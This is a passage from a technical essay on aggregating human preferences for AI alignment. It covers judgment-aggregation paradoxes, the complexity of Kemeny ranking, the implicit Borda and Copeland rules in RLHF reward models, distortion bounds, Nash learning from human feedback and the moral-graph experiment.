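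A higher quota helps with this kind of decision, by the same counting argument that ruled out cycles. Suppose damages require K conditions to hold, and the group accepts a condition only if more than a share of 1 − 1/K of the judges accept it. If the group accepts all K conditions, at least one judge must accept all of them and therefore favour damages.

Other decisions have no such remedy. Suppose an assistant should suggest emergency help when a message shows at least two of four warning signs, and three people judge a message as follows:

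| | Sign 1 | Sign 2 | Sign 3 | Sign 4 | Suggest help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Everyone thinks the assistant should suggest help, but only one sign has majority support, so under premise-based voting the assistant doesn't suggest it. Requiring unanimity for each sign gives the same result. Accepting a sign when at least one person sees it fixes this case but can cause the opposite error. If each person sees only one sign, and each sees a different one, the group accepts three signs and the assistant suggests help, which nobody wants.

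Nehring proves that the problem is general for rules that decide each premise separately, never count extra support against a premise and respect unanimity on each one. If a decision requires at least L of K premises, with L more than one and less than K, majority voting never overrides a unanimous conclusion when K is three. When K is four or more, every non-dictatorial rule of this kind does so for some combination of individual judgments. The same is true of any decision that depends on five or more premises, provided that no premise counts for the decision in some cases and against it in others, and no single premise is necessary or sufficient.

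Nehring argues that a group should follow a unanimous conclusion when its members share a self-interest in the outcome, but that the case for doing so is weak when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. People choosing how an assistant should answer their own health questions are close to the first situation, while people setting a policy for millions of strangers are closer to the second. The policymakers' reasons matter more because the policy will have to cover cases they never discussed. Many surveys about AI values probably involve both situations.

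### Returning one participant's graph

A group can avoid contradictions by adopting the graph of one well-chosen participant. Endriss and Grandi call these representative-voter rules. The choice of participant depends on everyone's reports, so the rules aren't dictatorships. The resulting graph has every property that all the individual graphs share, including transitivity and completeness, and it contains every edge that everyone accepts.

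The rule needs a measure of who is representative. Endriss and Grandi suggest choosing the participant closest to the majority graph, but in the running example this produces a tie, because each of the three rankings reverses exactly one majority edge. If the measure is instead total disagreement with the other participants, the four people who rank A over B over C have the lowest total, so the group adopts their ranking, which Kemeny's rule also selects.

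The best participant's ranking isn't always the best ranking overall, but it has at most twice the minimum number of disagreements:

1. Let K be Kemeny's ranking and T its total distance from the n participants.
2. The distance between two participants is at most the distance from one to K plus the distance from K to the other.
3. So the total distance from participant i to everyone is at most n times the distance from i to K, plus T.
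4. Averaged over all participants, the first part is T, so the average total is at most 2T. At least one participant does no worse than the average.

The argument also works for judgments. However, a guarantee of this size can fail to rule anything out. In the nine-person example, the minimum is 10 disagreements and the worst ranking has 17, so all six rankings meet the guarantee. The same is true whenever at least a third of the participants are on each side of every comparison.

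One person's graph also includes that person's mistakes, and it is useful only if they have compared most of the values. In a large survey, each participant may see only a handful.

### How hard is it to compute a collective result?

Counting votes on edges or premises is quick, but finding Kemeny's ranking can be slow. Ten values allow 3,628,800 rankings, and 85 values allow about 2.8 × 10¹²⁸. An algorithm doesn't need to check them all, but Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of values.

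Having few participants doesn't make the problem much easier. With two people, either person's ranking is optimal, but in 2001 Dwork and colleagues proved that the problem is hard for four people and every larger even number. Their question about three people remained open until July 2026, when Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, and Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, independently proved that it is hard for three as well. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the construction behind Peters's proof.

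Both proofs start from the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In Peters's version, each point becomes a block of values with two equally good internal orders, one for each group. Each link becomes a pair of extra values that cause fewer disagreements when its endpoints are in different groups. A fast way to find the best ranking would therefore also be a fast way to find the best division, which is known to be hard. Adding two people with opposite rankings changes no majority margin, so the result extends from three people to five, seven and so on.

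The exact difficulty depends on the question:

| Question | Complexity |
| --- | --- |
| Does some ranking have at most k disagreements? | NP-complete, even for three people |
| Is a given ranking optimal? | coNP-complete, even for three people |
| Does a given value come first in some optimal ranking? | Θ₂ᵖ-complete, even for three people |
| Does some closest set of judgments contain given propositions? | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
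| What does a quota rule accept? | Polynomial time |
| What does premise-based voting accept, with atomic premises? | Polynomial time |

The coNP result matters for accountability. If a developer claims that its published ranking is optimal, a critic can refute the claim by producing a better ranking, but no known method gives a short proof of the claim every time it is true.

Problems in the class Θ₂ᵖ can be solved quickly given the answers to a small number of NP questions. Endriss and colleagues show how this works for judgments. They ask whether any consistent result has at most k disagreements, halving the range of k each time until they find the minimum. They then ask whether a result with that minimum contains the required propositions. *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (2018) reports that this problem is at least as hard as any in Θ₂ᵖ for all the judgment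 procedures it considers, and looks for restricted agendas that make it easier.

These results concern the worst case. If every comparison is decided by a majority of more than two thirds, the majority preferences can't form a cycle of three options. When every pair of options is compared, ruling out cycles of three also rules out longer ones, so the majority preferences already form a ranking, which is the only one Kemeny's method can choose. Madarasi proves that the problem becomes hard once majorities of exactly two thirds are allowed.

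### Which rule suits how many values?

| Rule | Consistent | Equal treatment | Keeps unanimous verdicts | Computation | Choice of premises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kemeny | Yes | Yes, except in ties | For rankings, but not all judgments | Hard | None |
| Premise-based | If the premises can't conflict | Of people only | No | Easy | Premises |
| Conclusion-based | If the conclusions can't conflict | Of people only | On conclusions only | Easy | Conclusions |
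| Sequential, fixed order | Yes | Of people only | No | Easy for rankings | An order |
| Ranked agenda | Yes | Yes, except in ties | Yes | Easy for rankings with a fixed tie-break | None |
| Representative voter | Yes | Yes, except in ties | Yes | Easy | None |

A developer can usually compute Kemeny's ranking exactly for tens of values. A standard method gives each ordered pair a variable that is 0 or 1 and adds two constraints for every three values, one to rule out a cycle in each direction. That makes 323,400 constraints for 100 values and more than 332 million for 1,000. Phung and Hamel report that commercial solvers become slow and unstable from about 100 values.

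For hundreds of values, preprocessing makes a large difference. Phung and Hamel identify pairs whose order must be the same in every optimal ranking, because the majority is too strong for the values between them to outweigh. They then split the remaining problem into blocks and solve each one separately. They tested this on simulated rankings of 500 values by ten voters, and its success depended on how much the voters agreed:

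| Chance that a voter orders two neighbouring values correctly | Pairs settled in advance | Average size of the largest block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57% | 99.8% | 12 |
| 53% | 98.7% | 155 |
| 51% | 95.0% | 498 |

In the last row, the method settled almost all the pairs but still left nearly every value in one block. When people disagree this much, the ranked agenda rule is a reasonable substitute. Its result is quick to compute, and each majority it overrides can be explained by stronger ones.

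For thousands of values, approximation is the realistic option. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) discusses a ranking that minimises the total number of places the values move from their positions in participants' rankings. Computing it for n values takes time proportional to n ln n, and the result has at most twice the minimum number of disagreements. Choosing the best of the participants' own rankings gives the same guarantee. Developers can also score each value individually, using its places in the rankings (Borda's method) or the links in a graph (PageRank).

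At that scale, though, the shortage of comparisons may matter more than computation. If 500 people make 20 comparisons each, the developer has 10,000. That averages about 23 per pair for 30 values, but only one for every four or five pairs for 300 values, and one for every 450 pairs for 3,000. With so few comparisons, the graph may split into separate pieces. This makes Kemeny's problem easier, because no cycle can run through two pieces, but the tie-break alone decides the order of values in different pieces.

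## What does training on human preferences do with disagreement?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) already contains a rule for aggregating preferences. Under idealised conditions, this rule is Borda's method, which ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the others. Like Kemeny's rule, it uses all the comparisons together to rank the options and violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

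### The voting rule inside the reward model

A reward model r gives each answer a score. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of someone choosing answer y over answer z depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Each comparison in the data adds log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. This term is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one.

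If everyone judges by the same underlying scores and makes only random errors, this procedure recovers those scores. If people disagree, there may be no scores that fit all the comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that the fitted scores then rank answers by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity behind this result to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments.

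Let p(y, z) be the share of people who prefer answer y to answer z. The Borda score of y is the sum of p(y, z) over every other answer z. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give every answer any score.

1. If r(y) rises slightly, the average loss on the pair y and z changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z). This is the predicted share minus the actual share.
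2. At the minimum, these differences add up to zero over all the other answers z. The predicted shares for y therefore have the same sum as the actual shares, which is y's Borda score.
3. Add ½ to both sides, as if y were also compared with itself. The predicted side is now f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all answers z. The function f is the same for every answer.
4. Since f(t) increases with t, an answer has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

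Developers often add a penalty on large scores so that a minimum always exists. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the penalty only adds a multiple of r(y) to the predicted side. That side still increases with r(y), so the ranking is still Borda's.

Suppose a model writes three replies to the patient with the painful diagnosis. Reply A explains plainly what the diagnosis implies, reply B comforts the patient, and reply C asks what the patient wants to know. If the nine people rank the replies as they ranked the three values, the comparisons come out like this:

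| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score (votes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| B | 2 | – | 6 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 3 | – | 8 |

Reply A gets the highest reward, about 0.45 above the other two, which tie. The reward model therefore predicts that 61% of people prefer A to each of the others, but the true figures are 78% against B and 44% against C. The model gets A's total right by averaging a large win over B and a narrow loss to C, and the scores no longer show the majority cycle.

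The next stage of training can turn this modest lead into near certainty. In the ideal case, the final model gives each reply a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(s·r(y)), where s increases as the penalty for drifting from the original model weakens. If the original model writes the three replies equally often, A's probability rises from 33% to 44% when s is 1, and to 98% when s is 10.

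Borda's method can also fail to pick a majority's favourite. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three people rank blue over red over green, and two rank red over green over blue. Red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although three of the five people like blue best. One can defend this result because nobody ranks red last. Halpern and colleagues say Borda's method favours broadly acceptable compromises, and report the classic criticism that it rewards blandness.

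### Removing or copying an answer

Independence fails because the order of A and C depends on whether the model also writes reply B. Without B, C beats A by 5 to 4. The list of options in RLHF depends largely on which answers a language model happens to generate, whereas someone draws up the list of candidates in an election deliberately.

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose the model also writes C′, a slightly clumsier version of C, and all nine people rank it just below C:

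| Reply | Score without C′ | Score with C′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 11 | 15 |
| B | 8 | 14 |
| C | 8 | 17 |
| C′ | – | 8 |

Reply C now leads because it gains nine votes against its own copy. People can also manipulate the result by adding answers.

The effect is different when people can't tell the copies apart and choose between them at random. Each copy then gets, on average, only 4.5 votes against each other copy. With three versions of C, reply B leads with 20 points, ahead of A with 19 and each version of C with 17. Duplicating an answer can thus help its strongest opponent. Here, B beats each version of C by 6 votes to 3, so that win counts three times.

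Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a sufficiently close copy of an answer barely changes the rewards. They prove that standard reward fitting lacks this property. Their remedy weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it, so copies share a weight instead of each counting in full. In the last example, if the three versions of C together weigh as much as A or B alone, A leads again. The remedy requires a measure of distance between answers, and someone has to decide when two answers are close. A refusal and a refusal with a helpline number may be nearly identical by that measure but very different to the user.

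Procaccia and colleagues tested the effect on text by having GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of labeller, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original descriptions, the standard reward model scored romance highest. After they added near-copies, it scored art highest, while the weighted version hardly changed. The problem can therefore arise with neural networks and real text, but the test used only one prompt and simulated labellers, and Procaccia and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common the problem is.

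### What if the majority settles each label first?

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects collect several opinions on a pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. Each share p(y, z) then becomes 0 or 1, and the Borda score becomes the number of other answers that y beats by majority. Ranking answers by this number is Copeland's rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that reward fitting on majority labels follows this rule.

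If one option beats every other by majority (a Condorcet winner), Copeland's rule always ranks it first, so it picks blue in the colour example. But the rule ignores the size of each majority, so a 5 to 4 win counts as much as a unanimous one. In the nine-person example, each reply wins one comparison and all three tie. Adding C′ gives B and C two wins each and breaks the tie in their favour, so Copeland's rule is sensitive to copies too.

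Developers can also change the voting rule by changing the loss. *Differential Voting* (2026) proposes losses designed to approximate Copeland's or Kemeny's rule and studies them on synthetic preferences.

Xiao and colleagues argue that standard RLHF behaves like Copeland's rule because developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair, so the recorded share of judges who prefer a given answer is either 0 or 1. They prove that if one answer wins all its comparisons in such data, the reward model ranks it first, and they offer this as an explanation of RLHF's practical success.

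I think this explains less than it seems to, because a single labeller's choice counts as the majority for each pair but may not reflect the population. If a randomly chosen member of the nine judges each pair, A wins both its comparisons about 35% of the time, C about 19% and B about 15%. The rest of the time, the labels form a cycle. The theorem guarantees that the reward model follows the labels, but different labellers could have produced a different winner. A reward model trained on many similar prompts will also tend to average over their labellers, which brings it back towards Borda's method.

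### When the reward model overrules everyone

With an unrestricted reward model, Borda's method respects unanimity. If everyone ranks y above z, then y does at least as well as z against every other answer and also beats z directly. Real reward models can't score each answer separately, because they have to predict scores for answers that nobody has judged.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study linear reward models, which score each answer with a weighted sum of numbers that describe it. They prove that for the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of similar losses, the best-fitting reward model can score one answer higher even when everyone prefers the other.

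*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why with an example that needs only one person. The numbers below follow its construction. The person scores answers with weights of 0.5 and 1 on two features. Training can set the two weights to any values whose squares add up to one.

| Answer | Features | Person's score | Reward model's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
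| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | about 1 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.005 | about −0.01 |

The person prefers a to c and c to b. Answer a differs from the other two mainly in the first feature, so training reduces the loss most by putting nearly all the weight on that feature. The resulting weights are about 1 and 0.004, which wrongly place c below b. Moving enough weight away from the first feature to correct this order would increase the total loss, because the difference between b and c is small.

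Ge and colleagues don't limit the weights, but disagreement has a similar effect. When some people prefer y to z and others prefer z to y, a large gap between their scores increases the training loss, whichever scores higher. Disputed comparisons therefore keep the weights small, and the scores can go against a preference everyone shares if the two options differ only slightly.

More flexible models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can persist when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded weights. For polynomials of degree d, their example uses d(d + 1) + 2 answers, so a more flexible model needs a larger counterexample. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a large reward model will contradict a preference that everyone shares when there are only a few answers.

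Thousands of labellers rarely all agree. Unanimity is more common when the "voters" are a few written principles, as Hollender and Kraiczy suggest for systems trained to follow a constitution. One answer can easily be more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, and a reward model that scored the worse answer higher would be hard to defend.

There are some remedies for linear models:

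- Ge and colleagues construct a version of Copeland's rule that respects unanimity and follows the majority ranking whenever one exists and a linear model can represent it. Using majority labels alone isn't enough, because they prove that every linear rule based only on majorities can violate unanimity.
- *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives an algorithm that violates these two conditions less often than Bradley–Terry fitting on synthetic and real preference data.
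- Hollender and Kraiczy keep the standard kind of training and change the data. They prove that unanimity returns, under suitable assumptions, if the differences between compared answers are all equally large and point equally often in every direction. Real datasets won't meet this condition exactly, but it suggests that developers should choose their comparisons deliberately.

### How much average welfare can comparisons lose?

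All these failures might be acceptable if RLHF still gave people good answers on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far a method can fall short of the best achievable average, assuming that each answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of two means that the method can lose half the best achievable average utility.

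Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic function, u is the person's utility, and β measures how reliably people choose the better answer. If utilities range from 0 to 1 and someone picks the worst answer over the best 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

Even unlimited comparisons can fail to identify the best answer. Suppose β is 4.6 and 19% of people give answer a utility 1 and the rest 0, while the other 81% give a utility 0 and every other answer 0.1. The minority almost always chooses a, but the majority chooses against it only about 61% of the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits the population evenly. Yet a's average utility is about 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. If there are many answers and each person makes one comparison, any method is essentially guessing and will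 probably miss a.

By making the majority's preference even weaker, Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 2.34 when β is 4.6, and close to β/2 when β is large. If people make more comparisons, the limit still applies to any method that rarely picks an answer that loses a majority vote against every other answer.

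Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, RLHF picks the Borda winner. RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the theoretical minimum, or about 5.5 when β is 4.6. For large β, its worst-case distortion is at least about β, twice that minimum. In this analysis, the same results hold for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

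A limit on drift from the original model can make the outcome much worse. Suppose most people get utility 1 from answer c, a little from a and none from b, while a tiny minority likes only b. If nearly all comparisons involve c, both a and b usually lose, but b can win slightly more often than a because the minority prefers it so strongly. This does no harm if the model can switch to c. But if the original model almost never writes c, the limit keeps c rare, and training moves the model from a toward b. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with β. If developers choose the two answers in a pair together instead of drawing them independently, the distortion may be unbounded.

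Oko, Ulichney and colleagues find in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model writes. When both sets of answers follow the same distribution, RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards has distortion of at most a constant times β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of answers from the model they are about to train, instead of reusing comparisons of another model's answers.

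All these bounds depend on adding up different people's utilities, which Arrow considered meaningless. They also assume that people with strong preferences choose more consistently, so someone who always picks the slightly better answer would appear to care as much as someone whose health depends on the choice. The bounds describe worst cases, and a typical population may lose far less.

### Training on the preferences directly

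Reward scores can't represent a cycle of preferences, because A can't score above B, B above C and C above A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) avoids this problem by training the language model on pairwise preferences without converting them into scores. It treats training as a game in which two models each write an answer, and each is trained to maximize the probability that people prefer its answer. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither model can raise that probability by changing how it answers.

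For one prompt with a fixed list of answers, the solution is what social choice theorists call a maximal lottery, which assigns probabilities to the answers so that, on average, people don't prefer any other answer or lottery to it. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that one always exists, whereas Copeland's rule often produces ties. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets probability one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if there is no Condorcet winner and no pair of answers ties, there must be a majority cycle. The lottery may then spread over several answers.

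In the nine-person example, A beats B by five votes, B beats C by three and C beats A by one. The maximal lottery gives A probability 3/9, B 1/9 and C 5/9. We can check this by multiplying each reply's probability by its margin of victory or defeat:

| Opponent | A's contribution | B's contribution | C's contribution | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1/9 × (−5) | 5/9 × 1 | 0 |
| B | 3/9 × 5 | 0 | 5/9 × (−3) | 0 |
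| C | 3/9 × (−1) | 1/9 × 3 | 0 | 0 |

The lottery breaks even against every reply, so it breaks even against every mixture of them. Reply C gets the most weight because the only reply that beats it, B, loses heavily to A. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this method out, because the method returns probabilities instead of a ranking. But it still violates the spirit of Arrow's independence condition, since removing B changes the odds of C over A from 5:3 to certainty.

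Maximal lotteries handle copies better than Borda's method. The clumsier copy C′ gets probability zero and changes nothing else, while exact copies of C share its 5/9. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still affect the lottery, however similar they are to the original. For example, if two versions of C do equally well against A and B, the version preferred by even a slight majority gets the whole 5/9.

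Nash learning also achieves the lowest distortion that Gölz and colleagues show to be possible, about 2.34 when β is 4.6. The proof is short:

1. The equilibrium model wins at least half its comparisons against any model that is allowed to drift equally far, including the one with the highest average utility.
2. Let U be the equilibrium model's average utility and U* the highest. The equilibrium model's share of wins can exceed ½ by at most β(L·U − ℓ·U*), where L = ¼ is the slope of σ at zero and ℓ is its average slope between zero and β.
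3. By step 1, this amount can't be negative, so U*/U is at most L/ℓ, which equals the limit given above.

This guarantee doesn't depend on how developers choose the pairs or on how the original model behaves, provided every pair has some chance of appearing:

| Setting | RLHF's worst-case distortion | Nash learning's, for large β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit on drift | Between about β and a multiple of β² | About β/2 |
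| Limited drift, compared answers match the original model's | At most a multiple of β, with capped rewards | About β/2 |
| Limited drift, compared answers don't match | Can grow exponentially with β | About β/2 |
| Limited drift, answers in a pair chosen together | No bound in terms of β | About β/2 |

The analysis assumes that training finds the equilibrium. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves that one of its algorithms finds it in a simplified setting, and tests practical versions on text summarisation. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that a simple form of self-play can be unstable, proposes a more stable algorithm and applies it to large language models. A penalty for drift also changes the equilibrium, so the trained model's probabilities will generally differ from those of the maximal lottery.

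### What would a lottery mean for users?

A model that followed the nine people's lottery would give one patient in three the plain account, comfort one in nine, and ask the rest what they want to know. Patients in identical situations would get different replies by chance. One can defend this as a fair way to settle a disagreement that no single reply settles, but it is harder to defend to a patient who wanted a plain account and happened to get comfort.

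The lottery doesn't give each group its share, either. Four of the nine people like A best, but A gets only three ninths of the probability, while C gets five ninths with three supporters. When there are only two answers, the lottery always picks the majority's choice. Xiao and colleagues object to this kind of outcome because, if 60% of people prefer one answer, a model that always gives it ignores the other 40%. They suggest giving the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. That would represent the minority, but it would be a poor policy if the minority's answer were a mistake.

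Developers also have to preserve the randomness when they deploy the model. They can set many systems to choose the most probable output every time, which in this example would turn the lottery into a rule that always picks C. Within a conversation, the model should probably draw once and keep to the result, or it might comfort a patient in one message and contradict itself in the next.

Users can also repeat the lottery by asking again. If a model gives dangerous instructions one time in three and refuses otherwise, someone who asks in five separate conversations has an 87% chance of getting them. For requests like this, using a lottery is close to deciding to comply, so the developer needs a fixed answer.

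## What happened when people's comparisons of values were put into one graph?

When people choose between two answers, a developer has to guess which values guided the choice. Klingefjord and colleagues asked about the values directly and combined the replies into the first moral graph. Their 500 participants matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three deliberately divisive messages to ChatGPT: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent wants to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or a user asks what weapons the rioters of January 6th used.

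### From an interview to an edge

A GPT-4 chatbot asked each participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked about choices they had made or people they admired. It identified what the participant pays attention to when choosing and kept only what they considered part of living well. It then wrote a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of these points. Under the card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, the model should look for signs of genuine curiosity and for chances to guide users towards their passions. About 97% of participants got a card.

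Cards can separate values that share a name. For one person, honesty means matching claims to the evidence, and for another it means speaking from the heart when that feels risky. GPT-4 merged cards that would lead people to pay attention to exactly the same things, which left 85 values. When asked later, 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well.

The interview can also hide a disagreement. Klingefjord and colleagues publish a transcript in which a participant calls abortion murder, and the chatbot writes a card called "Religious Adherence", which tells ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objects that encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot asks whether the card fits if they think only of their own conversations. They answer "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot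 thanks them and ends the interview without showing a revised card. If the original card went into the graph, it covers users of every faith, although the participant accepted it only for Christians.

GPT-4 prepared the comparisons as well:

1. It grouped values that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of one another.
2. For each pair, it worked out what both values were really about and what the second clarified about the first.
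3. It wrote a story about someone who moves from the first value to the second in a particular context, such as advising a person in distress.
4. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person in them had become wiser.

### How many votes support an edge?

Klingefjord and colleagues describe an edge as a majority verdict. An earlier account of the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), gives stricter rules. Participants could answer that the person had become wiser, become less wise or moved to an unrelated concern, or that they weren't sure. The researchers dropped an edge if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too spread out, as measured by entropy. For 15 answers, a split of 13, 1, 1 and 0 has an entropy of about 0.7 bits, while a split of 6, 3, 3 and 3 has about 1.9 bits, close to the maximum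 of 2. The researchers also left out edges that would create loops.

The running example of nine people shows how much such thresholds matter. Majorities prefer candour (A) to comfort (B) by 7 to 2, comfort to autonomy (C) by 6 to 3, and autonomy to candour by 5 to 4.

| Opposition that rules out an edge | Edges left after removing cycles | Unbeaten values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 30% | B→A | Candour and autonomy |
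| More than 40% | B→A, C→B | Candour |
| 50% or more | None | All three |

In the last row, all three edges pass, but they form a cycle, so the developer removes them all. A slightly stricter test for disagreement would have produced a complete ranking.

In the trial, 71 candidate edges had enough votes to consider, and the Meaning Alignment Institute dropped only two of them because people disagreed about the direction. The later paper counts 100 edges, perhaps because of a lower vote threshold or a different counting method. It doesn't report the number of votes per edge, but if 500 people judged three stories each, they cast 1,500 votes, an average of at most 15 per edge. The average is lower if some votes went to stories that never became edges.

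Fifteen votes are enough to detect broad agreement. If 80% of the public would accept an edge, a random sample of 15 has a majority for it more than 99% of the time, falling to 79% if only 60% would. An evenly divided public would produce a split of 12 to 3 or wider only 3.5% of the time, but with five votes it would split 4 to 1 or wider 38% of the time. So the small number of contested edges is good evidence of agreement if the votes were spread evenly across edges, and weaker evidence if many edges had only a handful.

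These calculations assume that the voters on each edge are a random sample, which they weren't, because the software showed people stories about values similar to their own. Although the 500 participants represented the US population in several respects, the dozen or so who judged a particular edge were people already interested in that kind of value.

### How PageRank picks a winner

Klingefjord and colleagues found the winning values in each context with PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. It scores each value by the share of time a random walker through the graph would spend there. At each step, the walker follows a randomly chosen arrow to a wiser value with probability 0.85, the usual setting, and otherwise jumps to any value at random. If no arrow leads onward, the walker always jumps.

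Suppose a group accepts that candour is wiser than comfort, that candour is wiser than hope, and that autonomy is wiser than candour.

1. Random jumps give every value the same amount, t. Comfort and hope have no arrows leading to them, so each scores t.
2. Candour gets t from jumps and 0.85t from each of the other two, which makes 2.7t.
3. Autonomy gets t from jumps and 0.85 × 2.7t from candour, which makes about 3.3t.
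4. The scores must add up to one, so t is about 0.125. Autonomy scores 41%, candour 34%, and comfort and hope 12.5% each.

Candour beats two values directly and autonomy beats only one, but autonomy wins because it inherits candour's support. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (2023) defends this kind of inheritance with an example. Alice considers Betty's value more comprehensive than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Alice has shown that she trusts Betty's judgment on this subject, so her vote can also count towards Carla's value. The Institute considers this especially fair when the graph has no cycles.

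But Alice endorsed Betty's value, and she may still disagree with Betty about Carla's. In the trial, the software chose stories by similarity of theme, so the people who judged the second step may not have held the middle value. If they didn't, the argument from Betty's experience is weaker.

The developer chooses how far support should travel along the graph's arrows. In the example, autonomy beats candour only if the probability of following an arrow is above one half. The Institute included a similar setting in its original design and acknowledged a possible trade-off between wisdom and democratic legitimacy, with legitimacy greatest if only direct votes counted.

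PageRank also gives a lot of influence to voters near the end of a chain. Suppose dozens of people put candour above comfort and hope, but only five compare candour with autonomy, and four of them favour autonomy. If one of those four had chosen candour, the developer might have dropped the edge as contested. Candour would then lead with 47%, and autonomy would fall to 18%.

The winner can also be a value that everyone considers less wise than another. Suppose the group accepts that autonomy, patience and courage are each wiser than candour. Candour still receives support from comfort and hope, but it now splits the support it passes on among three values. It scores 27%, and each of the three wiser values scores 18%. A model that retrieves the highest-scoring value would follow candour, even if every participant had voted for all three edges leading away from it. A developer can prevent this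 by considering only unbeaten values and using PageRank to choose among them.

PageRank's ranking of two values can also depend on which other values are in the graph. If the only edges are comfort→candour and hope→autonomy, candour and autonomy tie. If someone adds reassurance, a near-copy of comfort that also loses to candour, candour leads autonomy by 36% to 25%, although nobody has compared the two. Whether duplicate cards are merged therefore affects which value wins, and GPT-4 made most of the merging decisions in the trial.

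Klingefjord and colleagues chose PageRank because they wanted to find what they call the "forward edge" of wisdom instead of an average. As evidence that it does so, they cite "Informed Autonomy", the most common value (22%) in the 60 conversations where a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. As they added more participants' edges, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. This fits the hope that the graph can be used to identify expertise without anyone naming the experts first, but it is a single value, held by about 13 of these people. Showing that PageRank favours experience would require comparing many experts' values with equally common values from everyone else.

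### What can one small cycle show?

The design does not prevent cycles among majority edges. The quotas that rule out cycles count every participant, but here each majority is counted only among the people who saw a particular story. Klingefjord and colleagues found one small cycle, ignored its edges and described the resulting graph as coherent.

Ignoring a whole cycle can discard unanimous judgments. Suppose nine people accept B→A. Four of them also accept C→B but never see a story about A and C. The other five also accept A→C but never see a story about B and C. The three edges form a cycle even though nobody disagrees about any pair, so the developer drops all three, including the one that all nine accepted. Dropping only C→B, which has the fewest votes, would have broken the cycle.

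Sparse graphs have few opportunities for cycles, so finding only one may be only weak evidence that people agree. It takes 84 edges to connect 85 values without any loops. If the trial's 100 edges join different pairs of values in one connected graph, only 16 of them close a loop. (Each additional separate piece of the graph would add one.) If coin tosses decided the direction of every arrow, a loop of three edges would become a cycle a quarter of the time, and a loop of five edges one time in 16. The 16 loops would then produce about four cycles on average if they had three edges each, or one if they had five. Larger loops that combine several of these would add a few more. One cycle may therefore be fewer than chance would produce, but perhaps not by much. The low number of contested edges is stronger evidence of agreement.

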